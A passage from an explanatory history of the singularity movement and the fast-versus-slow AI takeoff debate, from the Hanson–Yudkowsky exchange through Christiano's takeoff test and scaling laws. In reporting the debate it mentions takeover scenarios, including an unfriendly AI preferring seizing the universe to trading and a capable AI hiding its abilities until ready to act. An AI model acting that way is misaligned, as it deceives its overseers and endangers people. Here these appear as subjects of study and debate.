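| Speed | little effect on the world until a threshold, then a rise too fast for people to respond | a transition of up to a few years, after which the economy doubles every week to month |
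| Locality | one project outgrows everyone else | several projects stay close together, and the economy as a whole speeds up |
| Architecture or content | a few insights into how minds work bring large jumps | most gains come from many small improvements and a growing stock of knowledge |
| Sharing | projects differ too much to use each other's advances | projects copy, hire and buy from each other, so leads are short |
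| Evidence | growth breaks with the historical series | the next acceleration resembles earlier ones |

Someone could agree with Hanson on one row and Yudkowsky on another. Progress could depend on a few insights that leak within months, or on huge amounts of content that only one rich project can afford to collect. AIs could also share a fast takeoff, which would satisfy Hanson's expectation about trade but still leave people unable to keep up. When Hanson asked why an AI in that position wouldn't simply trade with people, Yudkowsky gave an example in which an unfriendly AI gains 10 units from trading and 1,000 from taking over the universe. His conclusion follows from these numbers, but he chose them himself and assumed that the AI could take over at little risk.

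Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In spring 2012, Muehlhauser asked the writer Kaj Sotala to summarize and analyze the whole dispute, and Sotala circulated a draft that November. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the final version in its 2013 collection of the posts, along with a transcript of the 2011 debate and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report by Yudkowsky on how a takeoff might proceed. Hanson remained unpersuaded, and in 2014 he wrote another post on the subject, "I Still Don't Get Foom".

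## How did the singularity become a public movement, and why was it called a religion?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their blog in 2008, the singularity already had a yearly conference and a name for its supporters. In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus had called anyone who believed in the idea a "Singularitarian". Yudkowsky changed the meaning in "The Singularitarian Principles", which he published on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He used the word for people who work to bring about a singularity, rather than only expecting one, and who regard it as possible, beneficial and in no way mystical.

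### The Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May, with about 1,800 seats, according to Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006). According to the invitation, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Bostrom was to discuss whether superintelligence would reduce the risk of human extinction, and the novelist Cory Doctorow was to discuss whether technology would serve people or control them. The environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke from Maine through a life-size 3D display.

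Later Summits usually lasted two days, and from 2009 they alternated between New York and the San Francisco area. *Singularity Summit*, a page from the same institute under its later name, MIRI, puts regular attendance at over 800. An announcement from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, before a visit by the institute's staff gives a figure of about 1,000.

The speakers included Vinge, Chalmers and Hanson, and in 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year. The organisers also invited sceptics, which suggests that the movement wanted more than to confirm its members' beliefs. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be a period, not an event. In 2008 Kurzweil debated the science journalist John Horgan, who had just called the singularity a religious vision. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen spoke about a "great stagnation" in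 innovation.

But the subject also broadened. In 2012, about half of the 17 listed sessions were about something other than AI, including personal genomics, viruses and the decline of violence. An attendee could reasonably have concluded that "singularity" meant the future of science in general.

That December the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, an education company co-founded by Kurzweil. Singularity University (2012) announced that it had also acquired the Singularity Institute brand and the address singularity.org. In the announcement, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said that the meaning of the word "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the previous twelve years as mostly "movement-building", which had produced enough supporters and potential staff for the institute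 to concentrate on research. Most of the proceeds from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. In its market research, researchers had also said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the change because the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

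The sale required a new name, so the renaming alone is weak evidence that the staff had turned against the word. They hadn't given up the argument, since two days later the institute published Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he avoided "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and because it had acquired techno-utopian connotations unrelated to his argument. Executives were less careful with the word, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as saying that the singularity has begun.

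### Singularity University

According to the company, Peter Diamandis, who created the X Prize for private spaceflight, suggested a new kind of university to Kurzweil over dinner in 2008. NASA gives 20 September 2008 as the founding date and counts Pete Worden, the director of its Ames Research Center in California, among the founders. Singularity University opened on the Ames campus. It taught ten fields, including energy, law and finance, and one field combined AI, robotics and cognitive computing. Kurzweil told reporters that students would apply fast-growing information technologies to problems such as health and poverty. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the first session would have about 40 students.

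None of this required an intelligence explosion. The school taught that change was accelerating and that leaders should therefore act early. It used the word "exponential" far more loosely than the mathematicians and economists did. The price of computing had fallen roughly exponentially for decades, but a course on the future of finance or food isn't about exponential growth just because it involves computers.

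Singularity University never became an accredited university. It began as a nonprofit and became a for-profit company in the early 2010s, selling courses to executives and finding corporate partners. In March 2019 it bought Futurism, a digital media company (Singularity University, 2019). Eight months later its chief executive, Rob Nail, left, and the company planned to cut staff. A Bloomberg report, reprinted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, described an extended decline in which the company had lost an annual grant from Google and faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. *Singularity Group*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites a February 2021 MIT Technology Review report about a mostly maskless event that Diamandis led in Santa Monica. The event broke the local stay-at-home order and spread COVID-19 among attendees.

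The company survived, and in August 2025 it announced that it would offer online courses, according to Newsfile's *Singularity University*. It now calls itself "Singularity", and its page *Education for exponential times* describes the business as executive education and still advertises Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of technological change in a century. A five-day programme in Mountain View costs $15,900 and is limited to 120 participants. The sample timetable includes food, finance, mobility and a workshop on returning to work, but no session on machines that design better machines. The company reports more than 15,000 alumni. In South Africa, Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership* describes a year-long course in Johannesburg to help executives adopt AI. The company there also runs a conference called the Singularity Summit.

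### What did scientists think?

Scientists who commented on "the singularity" were often responding to different ideas. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the subject, which included Hanson's article on growth and an essay by Vinge. In the same issue, Horgan argued that neuroscientists didn't know the "neural code", the rules by which signals between brain cells carry information, so hopes of copying minds into computers were far ahead of the science. This objection, like Allen's later doubts about brain science, is a serious one for whole brain emulation but matters less for other kinds of AI.

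The magazine also asked well-known technologists for their opinions. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, said the singularity would never happen. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in it and pointed out that imagining a future doesn't make it likely. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded a company to build brain-like software, said that self-improving machines would run into limits on the size and speed of computers, so they would only reach the same place "a bit faster". His argument counts against endless growth, but Chalmers pointed out that such limits needn't be anywhere near the human level.

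The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the question at about the same time. Its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. In an interim report that August, the chairs reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They suggested explaining to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. But they also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

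The report shows what a group of leading researchers believed in 2009, but it gives little of the reasoning behind their scepticism. A reader can't tell whether they thought human-level AI was far off, expected each improvement to lead, on average, to less than one further improvement, or found the subject too vague. Only the second of these doubts is an objection to Good's argument itself.

Academic discussion became more detailed in 2013 with *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume edited by the computer scientist Amnon Eden and three philosophers. *Singularity Hypotheses* separated the idea that machines will become superintelligent from the idea that people will, through enhancement or uploading. It included critics alongside supporters and followed many chapters with short replies. This made it easier to see which claim an author was attacking.

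Surveys reached more researchers than the panel did. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI society, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The survey asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Among the most cited authors, they were 5% and 50%.

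In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues put the argument to researchers directly. They contacted everyone who had published at two major machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. The question described a feedback loop: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, progress could become more than ten times as fast. Those who received this question answered as follows when asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct":

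| Answer | Probability it stood for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half the respondents therefore gave the argument at least roughly even odds. The share was 54% in 2022, when 738 researchers took part, and again a little over half in 2023, when the organisers included more conferences and 2,778 people took part. Opinion barely changed between 2016 and 2023, even though language models improved greatly.

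The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so a respondent can accept the argument and still think AI will take a century to reach that point. It concerns the speed of technological progress, not how intelligent the machines become. The answers also depend on the time limit. In 2016 the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of human-level AI, but only a 20% chance that it would do so within two years. Many of these researchers seem to have doubted a sudden acceleration more than acceleration itself. The low response rates add uncertainty, because people who care about the subject may be more willing to answer.

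### The charge of religion

In his 2008 article Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and borrowed a phrase from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, "the rapture for nerds". Some evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture Jesus will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The phrase became popular as "the rapture of the nerds", which Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a comic novel in 2012. Horvitz told the *New York Times* in 2009 that such ideas resonated with the Rapture.

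As a joke, the phrase can apply to almost anyone who expects great changes. Several critics have made more specific accusations.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote "One-Half of a Manifesto" in 2000 against a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", whose followers treat people, and reality in general, as information processing. He compared their expectation of a moment when machines take over to religious teaching about the end of the world. He also argued that faster chips won't produce machines that can redesign themselves, because programmers struggle to write large programs that work reliably, even as hardware improves exponentially. In a 2010 newspaper article he described a new religion growing out of engineering culture. He worried that it might already lead people to think of a program as a mind and trust its judgement over their own.

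In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books about AI in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The apocalypses describe a corrupt world that will soon be replaced by a perfect one, where the faithful will live in new bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, where minds leave their mortal bodies for machines and live in a world of pure computation. In their version, evolution rather than God guarantees the outcome. He also argued that such promises win prestige and research money for robotics and AI.

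The comparison fits these authors well, as it does Yudkowsky in 1996, when he offered reaching the singularity as an interim meaning of life. It is a poor fit for the economists, since Hanson's models predict that most people won't be able to live on their wages, and Nordhaus looked for a singularity in the data and didn't find one. Geraci studied a particular body of popular writing, so his comparison can't be extended to everyone who thinks AI might improve itself.

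Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a different charge in their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic". Fideism is the view that faith doesn't need support from reason. They considered beliefs about events that are important, unobserved and distant in time, such as miracles. A rationalist would justify such a belief with a proof from premises that others can accept, and an empiricist would justify it with evidence that makes the event probable. They concluded that believers in an intelligence explosion had neither and were relying on faith alone, but they did not conclude that the explosion wouldn't happen.

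This charge is harder to dismiss because it concerns evidence, and it would apply even if the singularity didn't resemble a religion. It is a fair criticism of anyone who repeats Good's "unquestionably", since neither Good nor Chalmers showed that improvements would keep coming fast enough. But it applies only to people who are confident, and a confident denial would need evidence too. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Someone can think an explosion is 10% likely and worth preparing for without relying on faith.

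In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres examine the influence of the seven movements that form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, and have roots in early twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, visions of utopia and warnings of extinction have led companies to pursue artificial general intelligence, while workers and marginalised groups are harmed. They also argue that engineers cannot test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test it against. They recommend building systems for specific tasks instead.

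The bundle describes real connections, as the Summits' speaker lists show. But it also groups people who want opposite things, including some who want to build superintelligence quickly and others who want to stop anyone from building it. The argument about testing is the most useful part for judging the technology, and it doesn't depend on the movements' link to eugenics.

The usual reply to these comparisons is that a resemblance to religion doesn't refute an argument. Astronomers also predict an end of the world, when the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks this counts against their calculations. Kurzweil similarly answers Horgan that his forecasts came from data on computing. This is true of his price curves but less true of his claims about immortality, which would require far more than cheap computers.

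The charge that the movement is a religion gives readers a reason to discount its enthusiasm. People who hope to escape death or save the world have a motive to believe that the singularity is near, so their confidence is weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's. A loose definition makes this worse, because believers can keep announcing the singularity whatever happens.

One testable form of this suspicion is the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit them. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked it against a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline, and found no such clustering. But the institute later added a note to its newsletter warning that an error in the dataset had affected the paper's findings.

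## How did the dispute over fast and slow takeoff develop from 2013 to 2022?

Hanson and Yudkowsky finished their 2008 debate without agreeing on what would settle it. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky and Bostrom tried to describe takeoff in terms of effort and returns. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side of the dispute and proposed a test that could in principle be run on economic statistics.

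### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's argument into a question about investment. A mind can use some of its thinking to get a larger brain, a faster brain or a better design. The improved mind can then invest its better thinking in the same way. Yudkowsky called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Microeconomics studies how people and firms get the most out of what they invest, and he thought an AI would behave more like a firm than a physical process, because it could look for ways around an obstacle.

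He distinguished this from Hanson's models of economic growth, in which no worker designs a more intelligent one.

Yudkowsky returned to Fermi's reactor, adding a detail that explains its speed. Most neutrons from a splitting uranium atom come out at once, but about 0.6% come out later, as short-lived fission products break down. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 more, of which 0.9946 came out at once. The reaction couldn't sustain itself without the late neutrons, so the radiation took two minutes to double. If the neutrons that came out at once had reached 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

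Software corresponds to the prompt neutrons. An AI that rewrites its own code or gets access to more existing computers benefits almost immediately, while one that needs a new chip factory must wait years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires the quick improvements alone to sustain the process.

Yudkowsky sketched three scenarios:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work. Engineers could build a machine as able as von Neumann, but a million of them would achieve little more than one, and people would be cheaper.
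- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. One AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually as AIs get cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but said that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the quick improvements alone put k well above 1. The AI improves its software and takes over more computers, and by the time these gains run out it is able to invent better hardware.

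To illustrate the fizzle, suppose the gain from an investment is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains 3. If it adds those 3 units to its investment, the gain rises to 3.0013, and the next round adds less than a millionth of a unit. The AI does improve itself, but reinvesting its gains makes almost no difference.

As in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. For example, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that human progress had accelerated even though the human brain had not changed. He concluded that an AI that could improve its own brain should progress much faster.

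He called the comparison of the evolutionary steps "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. The second part of the argument also assumes that the unchanging brain was the main thing holding people back. If experiments, materials or the time to train new scientists limited them more, better brains would have helped less than he supposed.

Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it. People could then argue about causes instead of choosing between analogies. He presented this as an open problem and offered mostly informal arguments himself.

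### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the whole dispute into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort of a given quality it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Design effort can come from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world through better chips and published research, or from the system itself.

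Bostrom called the point at which the system starts to supply most of the effort the crossover. Let I be the system's intelligence, cI its own effort, E the effort of everyone else and k a constant recalcitrance. Then

dI/dt = (E + cI)/k

At the crossover, cI equals E, so intelligence rises twice as fast as the outsiders could raise it alone. Progress does not jump at this point. It looks like a straight line while E is much larger than cI, and it bends upwards as the system's share grows.

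Well past the crossover, E is negligible, and growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system gets more intelligent. In the table, I starts at 1 and c/k is 0.5 a year, so in every case the system initially improves at 50% a year.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | I after t years | Years to reach I = 2 | I = 10 | I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kI | dI/dt = c/k | 1 + ct/k | 2 | 18 | 1,998 |
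| k | dI/dt = cI/k | e^(ct/k) | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| k/I | dI/dt = cI²/k | 1/(1 − ct/k) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.998 |

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite after two years. If it is directly proportional, the system's growing ability exactly cancels the growing difficulty, and intelligence grows linearly even though the system does all the work of improving itself.

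Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it happened at all, would probably be explosive. He gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries. Developers might have far more computing power available than their program was using. A project might also be missing a single insight that, once found, could take the system from below the human level to well above it. These are good reasons to expect a burst of progress, but each source of gains would run out, so they don't show that recalcitrance would stay low afterwards.

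The main objection to the formula is that nobody can measure effort or recalcitrance independently of the progress they are meant to explain. Suppose a system's ability doubles every two years. One observer may say that effort is growing in step with ability and recalcitrance is constant, while another may say that better tools have made effort grow much faster, so recalcitrance must be rising. Both descriptions fit the record, because recalcitrance is just effort divided by progress. The choice of scale also matters, since exponential growth in I is a straight line if one measures intelligence by the logarithm of I.

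The formula is still useful for sorting out disagreements. Someone who expects AI to take over all AI research is making a claim about optimization power, while someone who expects ideas to get harder to find is making a claim about recalcitrance. Both can be right, and the speed of takeoff depends on which rises faster. An explosion can happen even if recalcitrance stays constant. If more intelligent systems are also cheaper, so that there are more copies and total effort grows as cI², the formula predicts that intelligence will reach infinity.

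### Christiano's test

Bostrom had classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed a different measure in "Takeoff Speeds", an essay he published on his blog in February 2018. He thought that people mainly disagreed about the world before superintelligence, so he defined a slow takeoff by what happens to the economy:

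There will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

World output currently doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano expected a period of years in which AI made the economy grow faster than any large economy ever has, before growth became faster still. In a fast takeoff, growth would go from ordinary rates to 100% a year or more without that intermediate period.

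A "slow" takeoff in this sense can still be an explosion. For example, an economy's output might be proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the year in which output becomes infinite. Its first four-year doubling would end four years before T, and its first one-year doubling would begin two years before T. This economy would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though its output becomes infinite. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. He was not certain that takeoff would be slow. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

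Christiano's argument has two steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent one.
2. The slightly less intelligent AI would already transform the world, with growth and military power almost as great.

The second step is economic. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because the investor would have had six months of enormous profits. Christiano therefore expected people to build every useful weaker version as soon as they could.

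He answered the argument from self-improvement in the same way. Before AI is great at improving itself, he argued, it will be mediocre at it, and the mediocre version will already be speeding up research. He didn't deny that the feedback would lead to runaway growth.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had stressed in 2008, was the most awkward case for Christiano. He replied that evolution had not been selecting for skill with technology. A simple change might have made chimpanzees far better at science, but evolution would not have favored it because chimpanzees face different tasks. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales leap from almost nothing to millions. Investors in AI want useful systems from the start, so Christiano thought they would be unlikely to overlook such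 an easy gain for long.

This is a good reason to reject a direct inference from apes to AI, but it depends on developers knowing which change to make. The dispute was therefore partly about whether AI still lacked some important idea that developers couldn't quickly find just by spending more money.

The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, researchers could test weaker systems and governments would have time to react, but many companies and countries would share control over the outcome. In a fast one, a single project might determine the outcome, and it would need a working method for controlling dangerous systems before it had one to test the method on.

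### How often does technology jump?

Christiano asked his opponents for historical examples of sudden progress, and the research project AI Impacts had spent several years collecting them. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In 2020 it reported that it had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

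The largest jump was the atomic bomb, which raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Another case was the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858, which was far larger than any earlier ship but failed as a passenger liner. It later laid the 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable, which was also on the list.

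These cases support Christiano's view that jumps are rare in the measures buyers care about most, such as cost. They are weaker evidence about how rare jumps are in general, because AI Impacts found its ten events in 37 trends by looking for suspected jumps, not by choosing technologies at random. The atomic bomb also shows that a jump can matter enormously to the world while the cost trend continues as before.

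### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned a different assumption, that a single machine would improve itself. He had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing a network, preparing data, training and testing, which developers can automate one at a time. As they do, AI helps them build better AI faster, but the improvement happens across the whole research process, and no program has to rewrite itself.

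He expected the result to be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job on request. One service would be developing new services. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent machine could do, without any single system having its own goals and a plan for the world.

Drexler's picture changes where the feedback takes place but doesn't determine how strong it is. Automated research could still accelerate very quickly, so his services are compatible with a fast takeoff. They matter more for whether takeoff is local and how dangerous it is. The weak point in his argument is that customers may prefer one system that can run an entire project to a hundred services that each need instructions, which would give companies a reason to build the kind of independent agent that Drexler considered unnecessary.

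### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on "Takeoff Speeds" section by section in an online chat and then debated it with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November.

Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker system usually comes first but denied that its effects must be nearly as large. For example, the almost critical nuclear reactor that existed an hour before the first critical one produced hardly any power. Similarly, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. He thought AI might also depend on a few discoveries that make everything else work, and that one team might find them before the rest of the field knew where to look.

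Christiano thought such secrets were rare in large industries. The Wright brothers could make a breakthrough in flight because few people were working on it, and their aircraft needed decades of improvement before it mattered much to travel. Once a technology is valuable, many people try to improve it, and most gains come from many small improvements. He believed AI had already passed its Wright brothers stage. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before any AI could take over.

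Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to settle the point with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky considered it a clear break in the trend. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the earlier rate of progress, then rechecked the ratings and raised this to about ten. He attributed the jump to how little money had gone into computer Go before. The explanation is plausible, but it means that a neglected part of AI can still jump a decade ahead when a rich company invests in it.

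Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. He thought governments would hold back self-driving cars and AI-built houses, just as they can take years to approve a vaccine that scientists design in a day. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it was ready to act. Christiano replied that explosive growth would start with chips, data centres, factories and robots, not with housing or medicine. But he concluded that Yudkowsky didn't really expect someone to appear from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if he did expect it with a dangerous one. The four-year test could therefore fail because of regulation, even without sudden progress in AI.

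Christiano and Yudkowsky stated their disagreement most clearly when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how long a takeoff might last. They agreed that an AI able to complete a takeoff in two hours would come after one that needed two years, but disagreed about how much later. Christiano supposed that the time an AI would need falls smoothly, perhaps by half every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the slower AI would exist about 13 years earlier and would have finished its takeoff long before the faster one could begin. Yudkowsky expected a threshold. An AI below it, left to itself, would never take off, however long it ran, while an AI just above it might take off very quickly.

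He again compared the threshold to the point at which a reactor's k passes 1. Christiano answered that human researchers are already improving AI, so an AI's contribution would add to theirs. He expected AI output to double about once a year until AI took over the research, and then in six months, three months and so on. Bostrom's crossover equation partly supports this, because in it the system's effort starts small and overtakes the outsiders' effort without a jump. But the equation assumes that the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence from the start. If an AI can contribute almost nothing until it masters some last essential skill, the rise would be much more abrupt.

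Christiano's doublings, like those in Chalmers's speed explosion, would reach infinity, and would do so within a year of AI taking over. The two men disagreed less about the final stage than about how much people would notice beforehand.

They then returned to apes, and neither persuaded the other. Christiano thought that humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly because they have larger brains with more neurons. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains several times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could easily have supported bigger brains. He argued that if size were enough, intelligence should have appeared much earlier, so primates must have had better algorithms. Christiano pointed out that birds do a lot with very small brains, which shows that evolution doesn't always produce intelligence even when an animal could support it. He added that chimpanzees are already exceptionally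 clever, so whatever makes humans special probably began before the two lines separated.

Others joined the discussion in the following days. Carl Shulman, who had argued against Hanson in 2008, took Christiano's side on sudden discoveries. He expected feedback loops to accelerate AI research greatly, but he argued that one new algorithm rarely produces a huge leap in computer science, and he saw no reason why one should do so just as the feedback was getting under way. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that we can learn almost nothing about how intelligence works from the sizes of ships and bridges, just as the record of gunpowder would have been a poor guide to nuclear physics. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that past technologies give a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of such a leap, perhaps 5%, and that he would raise it if someone showed him that general intelligence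 was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks.

Shah's reply explains why historical examples could not end the argument. People will set the base rate aside if they think general intelligence is new in kind, and keep it only if they think it is more of the same. Alexander called the exchange of favourite comparisons "reference class tennis". He thought Christiano had shown that the ape analogy should carry little weight, and noted that Yudkowsky kept using it even though Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes.

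### The Olympiad bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying he had been vindicated by events he hadn't predicted. They had surprising difficulty finding something to bet on. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, to start small and double every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect them before the dangerous period either.

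In November 2021 they finally disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school students in the world try to solve six hard problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms early the next year in the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

- The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing competition for AI systems called the IMO Grand Challenge.
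- Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.
- Christiano separately gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. This meant problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was about geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 algebra.

Yudkowsky objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers release the AI publicly before the contest. He said he was predicting only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later called the difference between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" the largest point of confusion, in a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

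The stakes were credit, measured in bits, rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

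In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. A reader commented under Christiano's post that the prediction market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result. Neither system solved problem 6, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition because it was a combinatorics problem, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

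Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result is weak evidence about takeoff. A single forecast at two-to-one odds does little to distinguish between two theories, and neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had also said that it would show little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated mathematics. A surprise there fits both Christiano's belief that neglected subjects can advance suddenly and Yudkowsky's belief that AI in general can.

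## How was the argument restated once progress came to depend on compute?

While Christiano and Yudkowsky argued using analogies to reactors and apes, other researchers had learned to predict how much a language model would improve before they trained it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks of many sizes to predict the next word of a text. They plotted the prediction error against network size, the amount of text and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The error fell along smooth curves, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's Chinchilla beat a network four times its size trained with the same compute, because Chinchilla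 was trained on more than four times as much text.

These scaling laws changed what self-improvement could mean. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to rewrite its own code, but developers get a better language model mainly by training a new one with more chips, better data or a more efficient method. The system that improves from one round to the next is therefore a research process made up of people, AI systems, experiments and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't prove that each round makes the next one easier.

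### Forecasts from training compute

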